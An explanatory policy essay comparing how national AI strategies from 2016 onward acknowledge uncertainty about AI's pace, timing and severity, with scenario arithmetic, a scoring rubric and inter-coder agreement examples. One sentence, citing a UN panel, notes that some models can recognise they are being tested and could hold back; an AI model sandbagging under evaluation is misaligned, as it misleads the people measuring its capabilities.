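# How national AI strategies express or suppress deep uncertainty about the course of AI

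## What is deep uncertainty, and where does it arise in AI policy?

In a national AI strategy, a government states what it wants from artificial intelligence and what it will do to get it. Governments have published these strategies since 2016, although experts disagree about the speed and timing of AI progress and about its dangers. How much of this disagreement do governments acknowledge, and do those that acknowledge it revise their policies faster when AI develops in ways they did not expect?

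Seven jurisdictions offer enough material for a comparison: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Canada, Singapore and Japan. Comparing them requires terms for different kinds of uncertainty, and the oldest of these terms come from economics.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, two terms that are often used interchangeably. Under risk, people do not know what will happen but can assign sound probabilities to the possible outcomes. For example, an insurer with long records on a million houses knows roughly how many will burn next year. Under uncertainty, nobody has a good basis for assigning probabilities, usually because the situation is too unlike earlier ones. The difference matters for policy because the textbook method of choosing between options requires probabilities.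 For each option, it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then selects the option with the highest total.

Knight's line has only two sides. Warren Walker, a policy analyst at Delft University of Technology, uses a finer scale that he developed with colleagues. Walker (2015), in *Adapt or Perish*, places four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

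- **Level 1.** Planners admit that they are not certain but do not measure by how much. At most they nudge the inputs of a model and see how far the answer moves.
- **Level 2.** Statistics can describe the doubt, as a forecast with a margin of error or as several futures with a probability for each. Knight's risk belongs here.
- **Level 3.** Planners can list several plausible futures but cannot say how likely each one is.
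- **Level 4.** Planners know only that they do not know.

Walker calls Level 4 *deep uncertainty*. His definition, which goes back to work by Robert Lempert and colleagues in 2003, is standard in the field of decision making under deep uncertainty. Uncertainty is deep when analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. A minister whose expert advisers confidently contradict one another therefore faces deep uncertainty, even if one of them is right. So do two ministers who share every forecast but disagree about how much economic growth to give up for a smaller chance of catastrophe.

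The scale and the definition do not fit together perfectly, because a list of futures without probabilities sounds like Level 3 but already meets the second part of the definition. In practice, the difference probably depends on how much planners trust the list. If they are sure it includes the real future, they only need to test a policy against each entry, but if it might not, they need a policy that can change.

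### Predicting and adapting

Planners usually forecast the most likely future, often by extending a trend, and choose the policy that does best in it. Walker calls this "predict-and-act." A policy chosen for one future can do badly if events depart even slightly from it. A sturdier variant tests plans against *scenarios*, which are coherent accounts of possible futures rather than forecasts. Planners then look for a *robust* policy, one that performs acceptably in most of the scenarios, even if it is best in none. But they still fix that policy when they adopt it.

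The alternative is to monitor and adapt. Planners start with a basic plan, work out how it could fail, and decide in advance which indicators to watch (signposts), which thresholds should prompt action (triggers), and what that action will be.

Flood defence shows the difference between predicting and adapting, and Walker lists the Thames Estuary among the places where planners have worked adaptively. An engineer who predicts would pick one figure for the sea level in 2100 and build a barrier to match. London floods if the figure is too low, and taxpayers pay for a bigger barrier than they need if it is too high. An engineer who adapts would strengthen the existing walls now, keep land free for a bigger barrier, measure the water every year, and order the barrier once the rise reaches an agreed level. This plan does not need a correct forecast for 2100, but it does need a reliable gauge and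 enough warning to finish the barrier in time.

Adaptive planning depends on measuring change and acting in time, and both are harder for AI than for a river. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), written by forty scientists, lists several problems with measuring what AI can do. AI models now score almost perfectly on many standard tests, so those tests can no longer show which of two very capable models is better. Some models have memorised the answers during training. Some can recognise that they are being tested, and could hold back. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, similarly reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure. A government that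 promises to monitor AI and adapt its plans therefore still has to show that it can do both.

### Pace, timing and severity

"The future of AI is uncertain" can mean at least three things. A government may be unsure how fast capabilities will grow (*pace*), when they will reach a given level (*timing*), or how bad the dangers will be (*severity*). It can be unsure about one of these without being unsure about the others.

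The best-known measure of the pace of AI progress is the length of software tasks that AI can finish, counted in the hours a human expert would need. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, estimated that this length doubles about every seven months. The United Nations panel gave a doubling time of four to seven months in July. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported a figure of 3.6 months from METR's November update.

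People who follow these numbers professionally still misjudge them. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time at software tasks of about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By early March, the estimate for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, was already around 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Faisal's November figure of about one working week is at the upper end of her January range.

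The timing of new abilities is also hard to predict, because they can appear suddenly even when AI improves steadily overall. Bengio and colleagues report that models' ability to add large numbers jumped once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. Forecasts of particular milestones have done poorly too. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, experts saw an even chance that AI would solve 75% of the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by 2030. The United Nations panel reports a top score of 88% in 2026, on a set that also includes harder problems. Some milestones also lack an agreed definition. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks, vary so much that two officials could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether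 it had arrived.

Severity depends on much besides the technology. According to the panel, US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI have seen a relative fall in employment of roughly 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on jobs, hours or wages. The panel also cites a large survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and skilled forecasters about AI's effect on US productivity. Most of their disagreement remained after the survey had fixed how fast AI would advance, and it concerned how the labour market would absorb the technology. This single survey about economic effects may not carry over to catastrophic risks, but it shows that knowing how fast AI will advance would still leave much uncertainty about how severe its effects will be.

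The evidence is even thinner for the most serious dangers. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Officials have to decide how to respond without knowing whether the models would do so. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that do not work if they act early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof.

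An official text can be candid about one of these three uncertainties and silent about another. The United Nations panel is open about severity. It repeats the evidence dilemma and notes that economic forecasts differ by a factor of ten. It is much less open about pace. Under the heading "Possible future artificial intelligence trajectories", it gives a single sequence, from early agents in the short term, through AI that reasons about causes, to self-improving agents and "exponential acceleration" in the long term. The sequence has no dates and no branch in which progress stops. The panel seems to have left these out for brevity rather than from conviction, since elsewhere it qualifies a projection with "if this rate of improvement continues". Another paper does the reverse, treating pace with great care and leaving severity aside.

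### Four futures to 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four broad scenarios. The OECD is a body of mostly wealthy democracies that advises governments on policy. Delegates from several governments commented on the paper, but it does not represent the official view of the OECD or its members.

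Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research literature and interviewed nine specialists in computer science and robotics from four continents. They also used standard foresight methods, such as scanning for early signs of change and mapping what drives progress, and extended existing trends to make the scenarios concrete. An OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. The evidence runs to October 2025. Each scenario is rated on nine abilities, from language to robotics. Hobbs and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios because they judged the uncertainty too great.

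| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Software tasks AI finishes half the time, mid-2030 | Assumption about growth | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Much as in 2025; people must prompt and check them closely | 4 hours | Task length doubles once, then stops | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants for well-defined tasks of hours or days | 2 days | Each doubling takes 30% longer | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
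| Progress continues | Able to do many digital jobs that take a person a month | 24 days | Doubling time stays the same | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Equal or superior to people at most or all cognitive tasks | More than a month | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000 to 2020 |

A simple reconstruction of the software column shows how little it takes to separate these futures. If AI could finish tasks of two and a quarter hours in October 2025, and that length doubles every seven months, it will double eight times in the 56 months to mid-2030. The result is 576 hours, or 24 days counted round the clock, which matches "progress continues".

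Now let the doubling time itself change. If the first doubling takes *T* months and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, then *n* doublings take

*T* × (*r*ⁿ − 1) / (*r* − 1) months.

With *T* = 7 and *r* = 1.3, fewer than five doublings fit in the period, and the task length reaches a little over two days. With *r* = 0.9, about fifteen fit, and the task length passes 70,000 hours, roughly the working hours of a human career. At this value of *r*, the formula gives an infinite task length after 70 months, so it must stop holding at some point. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether *r* is slightly above or slightly below one. Past data cannot settle that, because *r* depends on investment, energy, new ideas and how much AI speeds up its own development.

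Governments cannot rule out any of the four scenarios, according to Hobbs and colleagues, who found the evidence "insufficient to discount" them. The experts mostly expected something between "slows" and "continues", but all of them thought a wide range plausible. Some included AI that surpasses people at nearly everything by 2030, while others doubted that this would happen even over decades. The scenarios also don't cover every possibility, and one can follow another. For example, rapid progress to 2027 and then a plateau would fit none of them neatly. AI policy therefore belongs with deep uncertainty, although four futures without probabilities look at first like Level 3.

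The figures in the lower scenarios soon became outdated. The "stalls" scenario has AI finishing four-hour software tasks in mid-2030. Cotra's post, published about a month after the paper, gives a margin of error of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so even the low end is above four hours. By November 2026, the task length Faisal reports, a working week, was close to the "slows" figure for mid-2030. Progress could still plateau, but at a much higher level than the "stalls" scenario assumes. Progress is also uneven. Faisal adds that no model met METR's standard on work that calls for judgement and has no checkable answer.

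Bengio and colleagues print the same four scenarios and report "little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely". In a pilot study they cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it did between 2018 and 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%. Generalists with a strong forecasting record gave 8%, but raised that to 18% on the assumption that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects. The report's estimates of how much more efficient training methods become each year range from twofold to sixfold. Bengio and colleagues conclude that planning for several scenarios is "essential". They have also added shorter updates between the yearly editions, for the reason given in the title of an article in Transformer, a policy newsletter: *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

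The OECD paper and the safety report are not independent findings. The safety report took its scenarios from the OECD, and its writers had advised the OECD team. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the safety report, was one of the nine experts the OECD interviewed, and he also co-chairs the United Nations panel. These bodies agree partly because they draw on the same circle of people. Still, they agree that they cannot narrow the range, and a small circle with a settled view would more likely have produced a narrow one.

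Bengio and colleagues name many of the countries and organisations that nominated members of their advisory panel. Those named include six of the seven jurisdictions, all but the United States, so officials in those six almost certainly knew about the range.

### Kinds of official document

Whether such a range gets into print depends a good deal on what sort of document officials are writing.

A *headline strategy* is the document in which a government publicly announces its AI goals and measures. Its readers are investors, voters, rival governments, and the ministries whose budgets depend on it. A minister presents one to persuade people to commit money and careers to a direction, and discussing how AI progress might stop next year does not help persuade them. Headline strategies therefore tend to assume one future, often without describing it.

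A *foresight document* is an official study of possible futures that does not itself set policy. Civil servants can write in it about mass unemployment, or about an AI boom that fades, because nobody has to defend the passage as a plan. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* states, "This is not a statement of government policy." Because such documents are not policy, however, ministries do not have to act on them.

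A *risk register* is a government's list of dangers, usually with scores for likelihood and harm. The format assumes risk in Knight's sense. An official who believes that nobody can know the probability of losing control of an AI system must either enter a guess or leave the danger out. The guess then looks as reliable as a flood estimate in the same table, which may be based on a century of river measurements.

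A *statute* or an *executive order* has to be precise because people must obey it. A company needs to know whether a duty applies to it today, and a judge needs to be able to check. Drafters therefore write definitions, thresholds and dates, and have little use for "perhaps". If they doubt how AI will develop, they express that doubt through provisions such as a review date, an expiry clause, or a power for the regulator to move a threshold without a new law. A statute with no hedging words may therefore adapt better than a strategy that repeatedly mentions "a rapidly evolving technology". Unlike a statute, an order can often be replaced with the signature of a president or prime minister, which makes it quick to revise but also quick for a successor to undo.

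A government can therefore sound uncertain in its foresight work and certain in its strategy in the same year, and anyone who read only one would misjudge it. A fair comparison looks at strategies alongside strategies and laws alongside laws. It also has to check whether the doubts a government's analysts recorded reached the documents that allocate money or impose binding rules.

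## How can you tell whether a strategy admits uncertainty?

Officials can admit doubt and then plan as if they had none, so counting how often they write "uncertain" is a poor test. This has happened in climate planning. UNC's *Planning for an unknowable future* (2016) summarises doctoral research by Woodruff, who read local climate adaptation plans from across the United States. Most of the planners recognised uncertainty as a challenge, but very few used the methods that researchers recommend for handling it. People Woodruff interviewed in Boulder, Denver and Salem, Massachusetts, said it was difficult to stop planning for a single best estimate.

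A measure for AI strategies should therefore give some credit for admitting doubt and more for acting on it. The *uncertainty score* runs from 0 to 10, with up to two points for each of five markers.

| Marker | Kind of language | One point | Two points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Future capability is unknown | Hedged | A general remark that nobody can be sure where AI is heading | A statement of what is unknown, such as pace, timing or severity |
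| 2. A range, probabilities or scenarios | Scenario-based | A mention that AI could develop in more than one way | Numbers, or at least two futures described well enough to tell apart |
| 3. Assumptions that could fail | Scenario-based | A condition in passing, such as "if investment continues" | A named assumption, and what would change if it proved wrong |
| 4. Signposts | Adaptive | A promise to monitor AI | A named indicator |
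| 5. A date or trigger for revision | Adaptive | A promise to update the plan "as needed" | A date, or a threshold that starts a revision |

For each marker, a document gets the mark of its best passage, so repeating a hedge on every page adds nothing.

Someone who cares mainly about revision could reasonably double the points for the last two markers. The total can also mislead. A strategy with a frank chapter on possible futures and no plan to revisit them might score 6, all from the first three markers. A statute with a named threshold and a fixed review date would score only 4, all from the last two, but would probably change sooner. Reporting the points for hedged, scenario-based and adaptive language separately helps show this difference.

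### Signs of suppression

A low score means that the strategy doesn't express doubt. Readers can't tell from the score whether officials hid their doubts or never had any, but they can look at what officials wrote instead, where four habits are common.

One sign that a strategy doesn't admit uncertainty is language that makes AI's effects sound inevitable. Drafters write that AI "will" transform every industry, as though no failure or choice could affect the outcome. "Will" is harmless in a promise to fund 200 scholarships, because a government has the power to do that.

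A single dated target specifies one level of technology and one year for reaching it. A ministry can sensibly set a date for training a number of students, but it does not control when scientists make discoveries.

Drafters may also describe AI development as a race that their country must win, with a known finish line. This assumes everybody would recognise the finish line, but officials do not share a definition of AGI.

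The last habit is silence, where drafters list programmes and budgets but make no claim about how AI will develop. It is the hardest to notice because no particular sentence shows it. Sometimes drafters simply lack the space to discuss alternative futures, as in a two-page funding announcement.

None of these signs subtracts points. A government could set a dated target and also commit to reviewing it, and a coder should record both.

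### Two passages scored

The scores here are one reader's illustrative judgements. Another reader could fairly differ by a point or two on a long document.

The first passage comes from the 2017 AI plan of China's State Council, the country's cabinet. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, quotes it in a 2023 report: "by 2025, China will achieve major breakthroughs in basic theories for AI". The plan also called for some Chinese technologies to lead the world by then, and for AI to become the main force behind industrial upgrading.

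Marker 1 gets 0 because the drafters do not mention anything they don't know. Marker 2 also gets 0, since the word "some" leaves open which technologies will lead the world, but the drafters assume that at least some will. Marker 3 gets 0 because they name no condition for the breakthroughs, such as talent or access to chips. Marker 4 comes closer, since a target can serve as a signpost if somebody measures progress towards it, but it gets 0 because the passage gives no way to recognise a "major breakthrough". Marker 5 gets 0 because it requires a date for revising the plan, and 2025 is the deadline for meeting the target. The total is 0, as the passage contains only a dated target and a hint of a race. The full plan is much longer and could earn points elsewhere.

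*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) quotes the second passage, a measure from Spain's 2024 strategy: "Fostering more public-private collaboration in research and the application of cutting-edge technologies". Unlike the Chinese passage, which scores 0 on every marker because its drafters made a confident claim about the future, this one scores 0 because its drafters made no claim about the future.

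The Spanish measure might still be a fairly robust policy, because research partnerships would be of some use whether AI progress stalled or continued. The score measures only what governments write, and a government that writes nothing about uncertainty can still choose good policies.

An invented rewrite of the Chinese passage shows what would earn points:

> Nobody knows how capable AI will be in 2025. We assume that Chinese firms can keep buying advanced chips; if they cannot, we will move money from industry to chip research. Each year the science ministry will publish the error rates of the best translation systems, and we will revise our targets in 2020.

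The first sentence earns two points because it identifies what is unknown. The assumption about chips, the published error rate and the date in 2020 earn two points each. The rewrite gives no range or alternative futures, so it gets nothing for marker 2 and scores 8 in total.

### Would a second reader agree?

Scoring involves judgement, so researchers usually have two people code the same texts independently and then measure how far they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching decisions, but two people who guessed would also match quite often. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

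κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of decisions on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each coder chooses each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two coders read 50 passages and decide whether marker 1 is present. Both answer yes for 15 passages and both answer no for 25. They split on the other ten, with each coder answering yes to five that the other rejects. They agree on 40 of 50, so *p*ₒ is 0.80. Each coder says yes 40% of the time, so by chance they would both say yes to 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of passages and both say no to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. This makes *p*ₑ 0.52, and

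κ = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58.

The coders have covered 58% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, which sounds much less impressive than 80%.

Many of the disagreements between coders would probably come from phrases like "a rapidly evolving technology". One coder might read this as an admission that nobody knows where AI is going, while another might object that rapid change can still be predictable. A written rule can resolve this: a strategy gets the point for marker 1 only if its drafters say that something is not known, so this phrase alone does not count.

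The correction for chance agreement matters most when a feature is rare, as signposts are likely to be. Suppose two coders read 50 passages. Both find a signpost in one passage, each finds two more that the other does not, and neither finds any in the remaining 45. They agree on 92% of passages, almost entirely because neither found a signpost in most of them. Each coder finds no signpost in 94% of passages, so chance alone would produce agreement on about 89%, and kappa is only 0.29.

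Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad. Because each marker has three possible marks, weighted kappa is a better choice, since it counts a split between 0 and 2 as worse than one between 0 and 1. Azin and Zandhessami (2025) used both in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*. Their two coders reached a kappa of 0.78 when identifying the parts of each strategy and a weighted kappa of 0.72 when rating how closely those parts were linked, both above the 0.7 they took as acceptable. The coders then discussed their disagreements and referred hard cases to a third researcher.

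Checking whether two coders agree catches carelessness and vague definitions, but good agreement does not prove that a measure is sound, since both coders can apply a bad rule in the same way. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2023), in *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies*, report no agreement figure for their ratings of 34 countries. They place Canada in the lowest group for attention to the ethics of algorithms, yet in the same paragraph express surprise that it is not in that group. This is probably a slip of wording, but a second coder might have caught it.

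With only one reader, it isn't possible to calculate kappa, which measures agreement between readers. If seven governments are ranked by score and compared with how quickly they revised their policies, a disagreement of one or two points between readers could change the order.

### What earlier comparisons measured

Researchers have compared national AI strategies many times. The two hand-coded studies introduced earlier cover many countries. Two others look for statistical patterns in the texts: *Strategically constructed narratives on artificial intelligence* (Guenduez and Mettler, 2023) and *How countries write their AI futures* (Antoine and Chalmers, LSE Business Review, May 2026).

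| Study | Corpus | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guenduez and Mettler | AI policies of 33 countries | Topic modelling, then close reading | Six common narratives, and four roles for government: enabler, leader, regulator and user |
| Antoine and Chalmers | Latest strategy of each of 56 countries | Scores on eight themes, then clustering | Four clusters that do not match the familiar American, European and Chinese models |
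| Azin and Zandhessami | 15 to 20 national strategies | Two coders rate the links between goals, foresight methods and policy tools | Finland, Canada, the UK and Germany connect them most consistently |
| Faveri and Bhasin | 74 national and 3 regional strategies | Goals, approaches and principles coded as present or absent | Near-agreement on supporting research (71 of 74) and ethical use (68), but only 23 have human rights as a goal |

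Topic modelling software finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. Guenduez and Mettler used the structural version, which can also relate a topic's prominence to facts about a document, such as its year or country. In *Analysing AI-policy narratives*, Mettler and Gündüz explain that they chose machine learning because people cannot process so much text by hand.

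None of the four studies scores strategies for uncertainty or measures how quickly governments revise them. Guenduez and Mettler examine a related question, how governments play down risks or play up opportunities. But optimism is different from certainty, since a minister can be enthusiastic about AI while admitting to not knowing how it will develop, or can be certain that it will lead to disaster.

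Antoine and Chalmers score national AI strategies on ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. On these themes, China, Japan and Singapore fall into one cluster, the United States and Britain into another, and Canada into a third. None of the eight themes covers how a strategy treats uncertainty, so two governments in the same cluster could treat it in opposite ways.

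The codes in Faveri and Bhasin's list that come closest to admitting uncertainty are for anticipating changes in the labour market and in society. But a government that confidently predicts two million new jobs would qualify for the labour-market code. Their corpus includes updated strategies alongside the originals, so it contains evidence of revision. They use it to track which goals become more common, but don't examine what prompted an update or how long it took.

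Azin and Zandhessami come closest. They look for eight foresight methods and find scenario development in 55% of strategies and horizon scanning, a search for early signs of change, in 65%. Fewer governments may earn points for marker 2, because the coders also counted methods that drafters seemed to use without naming them, and because officials can run a scenario exercise and then publish only the future they prefer.

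The same study describes reviews, typically every 12 to 24 months, in the four countries with the most consistent strategies, but it does not code reviews across the whole sample. Its claim that Canada refreshes its strategy every two years looks doubtful, because Faveri and Bhasin date Canada's update to 2022, five years after the original. Officials may have reviewed the strategy in between without publishing a new one. Either way, promised reviews and completed revisions need to be checked separately.

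### Calibrated language

Some official writers have to state uncertainty much more precisely. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its authors a scale that ties words such as "likely" to probabilities. American intelligence analysts have a similar scale under *ICD 203*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

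The American rules followed a damaging failure. According to the National Intelligence University, the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required checks on whether intelligence analysts properly express uncertainty, and the first version of the directive implemented this requirement in 2007. ODNI later updated the directive.

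The table sets the IPCC's seven main terms beside the American bands, as given in *ICD 203 Seven-Point Probability Scale* (2026).

| IPCC term | Probability | ICD 203 term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
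| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The same word can mean different things on the two scales. An event with an 85% chance is "likely" to a climate scientist and "very likely" to an intelligence analyst, so readers can interpret these words precisely only if they know which scale the writer is using.

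National AI strategies have no such scale, and the hedges they use most are among the vaguest. In an early survey described in the CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions*, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers reported what probabilities they attached to common phrases. They largely agreed about "likely" and "probable", but not about "possible" or a wide variety of verb forms. The word "could" is similarly loose, so when a minister writes that AI "could" transform medicine, a reader can take it to mean almost anything from a remote chance to a confident forecast.

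The American directive covers more than probabilities. ODNI tells analysts to note what causes their uncertainty and how much a judgement depends on assumptions. Where appropriate, they should also identify indicators that would make them more or less certain. These instructions match markers 1, 3 and 4 quite closely. Marker 5 has no counterpart because analysts advise on policy but do not set it.

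It would be unfair to expect a strategy to read like an intelligence estimate; a foresight document is a closer match. Calibrated terms also require a probability, which some writers, such as those of the OECD's scenarios, decline to give. The IPCC partly addresses this by having authors rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, according to the evidence and how well it agrees. They can report this rating without giving a probability. Under Marker 2, well-described scenarios likewise earn full credit without numbers.

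### What word counts miss

A computer can count hedging words across thousands of pages, but it will include false matches and miss other signs of uncertainty. Ministers often promise to end "uncertainty" for business, meaning unclear rules, and a count would wrongly include this as doubt about AI. It would miss a statute's review date, which scores two points on marker 5 without needing a hedging word. It would also include boilerplate, such as a sentence about fast-moving technology that officials can copy from one strategy to the next without changing any decision.

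Translation can add or remove certainty. The Chinese original of the 2017 passage has no word for "will" with the verb for achieving breakthroughs, and the sentence is one step in a list of strategic goals. An equally fair translation might say that China "aims to achieve" them. The score would still be 0, but the passage would look less like a claim of inevitability. In Japanese, officials often end sentences with phrases such as *to kangaerareru*, roughly "it is thought that", which may express real doubt or just a formal style. Whether the translator keeps the phrase changes the count.

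Comparative studies often depend on such translations. Faveri and Bhasin excluded 11 strategies that were not in English. Their list does not mark China's or Japan's strategy as being in a foreign language, so they seem to have used English versions of both. A coder who reads the original should check the scores for important passages.

Finally, officials may put their doubts in an annex or a separate document. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) describes how this happens in Britain. The government's risk register requires a likelihood for each risk, covers only the near future, and excludes anything below a minimum likelihood. It also treats AI as a long-term pressure rather than a sudden emergency. It therefore omits AI crises that are hard to foresee. Officials explore a wider range of futures in separate scenario work, but that work focuses more on what those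 futures might look like than on what the government would do in them.

This exposes a weakness in the uncertainty score. A register full of percentages earns two points for marker 2 even if its rules exclude the most uncertain dangers. Coders should therefore also record what a document leaves out. They should count passages in an annex published with a strategy, noting where they appear, but score a separate foresight document on its own.

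Researchers also have to say which document they chose. Antoine and Chalmers used the American Action Plan of 2025, which put the United States in their growth-oriented cluster. They note that the government's shorter legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put it in a different cluster.

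## What did the first national AI strategies, from 2016 to 2022, say about the future of AI?

All seven jurisdictions already had at least one AI strategy or official plan when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The drafters mostly agreed that AI would matter enormously. They differed much more in whether they admitted how little anyone knew about its course, and the earliest document was the most open about this.

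### The American reports of 2016

In October 2016, the Obama White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. The report is a survey with recommendations rather than a flagship strategy, so its drafters had more room to express doubt.

They noted that AI had already improved faster than experts expected. In an image recognition contest, the best system's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, below the human rate of about 5%. They expected machines to overtake people at a growing number of specific tasks, but saw a "broad chasm" between such systems and general AI, now usually called AGI.

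The report contains three different answers to when general AI might arrive, each expressing less doubt than the one before. According to a footnote, expert opinion "ranges from 2030 to centuries from now". In the main text, the council endorses what it calls the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI is at least decades away. In the covering letter, which a busy official is most likely to read, two of Obama's advisers call its arrival within 20 years "very unlikely".

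The letter also fits poorly with other evidence in the report. The report cites a survey in which half of AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040, only four years after the letter's 20-year period ends. It calls such predictions highly uncertain and cites a review in which technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss. These are equally good reasons to distrust the survey and the letter's judgment of "very unlikely".

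On superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, the council concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Its argument relies only partly on the forecast. The council reasoned that in the near to medium term the government should do almost exactly the same things whether or not the fears are justified. It should tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems, and fund research on the longer-term ones. The council was claiming that this policy is robust, and the claim holds if every measure against the distant danger can wait until the danger is closer. If some measures take many years to prepare, as a flood barrier does, waiting could be a serious mistake, and the council did not consider that possibility in its passage on superintelligence.

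The drafters were more practical about monitoring. They had asked researchers how a government could recognise that general AI was getting closer, and they grouped the answers into three kinds of milestone:

- **Broader tasks.** One system handles a wide range of loosely defined work, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does.
- **Unified methods.** A single technique does what previously took several.
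- **Technical breakthroughs.** Researchers solve a specific problem, most often transfer learning, in which skill at one task speeds up learning another. Their example was a system that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly pick up Chinese-to-French translation or writing poetry in Russian.

The council recommended that one of its subcommittees watch for milestones, report regularly to senior officials, and update its list of milestones as expert opinion changed. These were proper signposts, published six years before ChatGPT, but they had no triggers, meaning that no one had to do anything beyond reporting when a milestone was reached.

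The same report also describes a more complete adaptive policy, for drones. A rule that took effect in August 2016 let licensed operators fly small commercial drones in daylight, within their sight and no higher than 400 feet. Regulators planned to relax these limits as experience and data showed how to do so safely. American officials evidently knew how to write a policy that changes with the evidence, but they wrote one for drones, a familiar technology, and not for general AI.

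In December 2016, the Executive Office of the President published a second report, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*. It quoted estimates that automation threatened between 9% and 47% of jobs over the next decade or two. It responded to this wide range mostly by recommending measures it considered worthwhile with or without AI, such as better schooling and unemployment insurance. It came close to setting a trigger for stronger steps, saying policymakers would need to consider them if AI displaced "a significant proportion of Americans", but it did not put a number on that proportion.

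The covering letter for this second report calls human-level AI within 20 years "unlikely", while the October letter calls it "very unlikely". The same two advisers signed both letters, ten weeks apart. On the scale that American intelligence analysts use, dropping the "very" would raise the probability from 5–20% to 20–45%. But neither letter refers to a scale, and the change may only be an edit to the wording.

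### Targets and programmes, 2017 to 2019

China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017. Its targets were for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs in basic theory by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry of more than 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025, and one trillion by 2030.

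Taken alone, the 2025 target scored 0 for uncertainty, but other passages in the Chinese plan are less confident. The plan says that the uncertainty of AI's development brings new challenges, and warns that AI could disrupt employment, privacy, law and international relations. It also provides for yearly and mid-term evaluations, and for adjustments based on progress and new technical trends. Although this allows the plan to be revised, its targets are fixed and it does not describe any other future. It does not say what Beijing would do if the breakthroughs came in 2019, in 2035 or in another country.

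Canada had announced its strategy a few months earlier, in the federal budget of March 2017. The government gave 125 million Canadian dollars to CIFAR, a research organisation, to attract researchers and support institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. One aim was to lead international thinking about AI's economic, ethical and legal implications, which suggests that officials thought these questions were still open. But they did not forecast how AI would develop or say that its development was uncertain.

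The European Commission and the EU's member states agreed a coordinated plan in December 2018. They concentrated on investment, data, skills and trust, with a goal of 20 billion euros a year in public and private money over the following decade. They did not describe how AI might develop, but they promised to monitor it and to review and update the plan every year. Officials did not keep to that timetable, and the full revision came in April 2021. The promise still earns points in the uncertainty score.

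In February 2019, President Donald Trump launched the American AI Initiative with an executive order, *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The order opens by declaring that the United States leads the world in AI and that keeping this lead is "of paramount importance". Its many dates are all deadlines for officials, including 90 days to invite requests for government data, 120 days for a plan to protect the American advantage, and 180 days for guidance on regulation. Trump put another committee of the same science council in charge and did not ask it to watch for milestones in AI.

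Trump could have ordered the monitoring that the council had recommended, since an executive order can easily require annual reports on milestones. But an executive order would not be expected to survey expert opinion as the 2016 report did.

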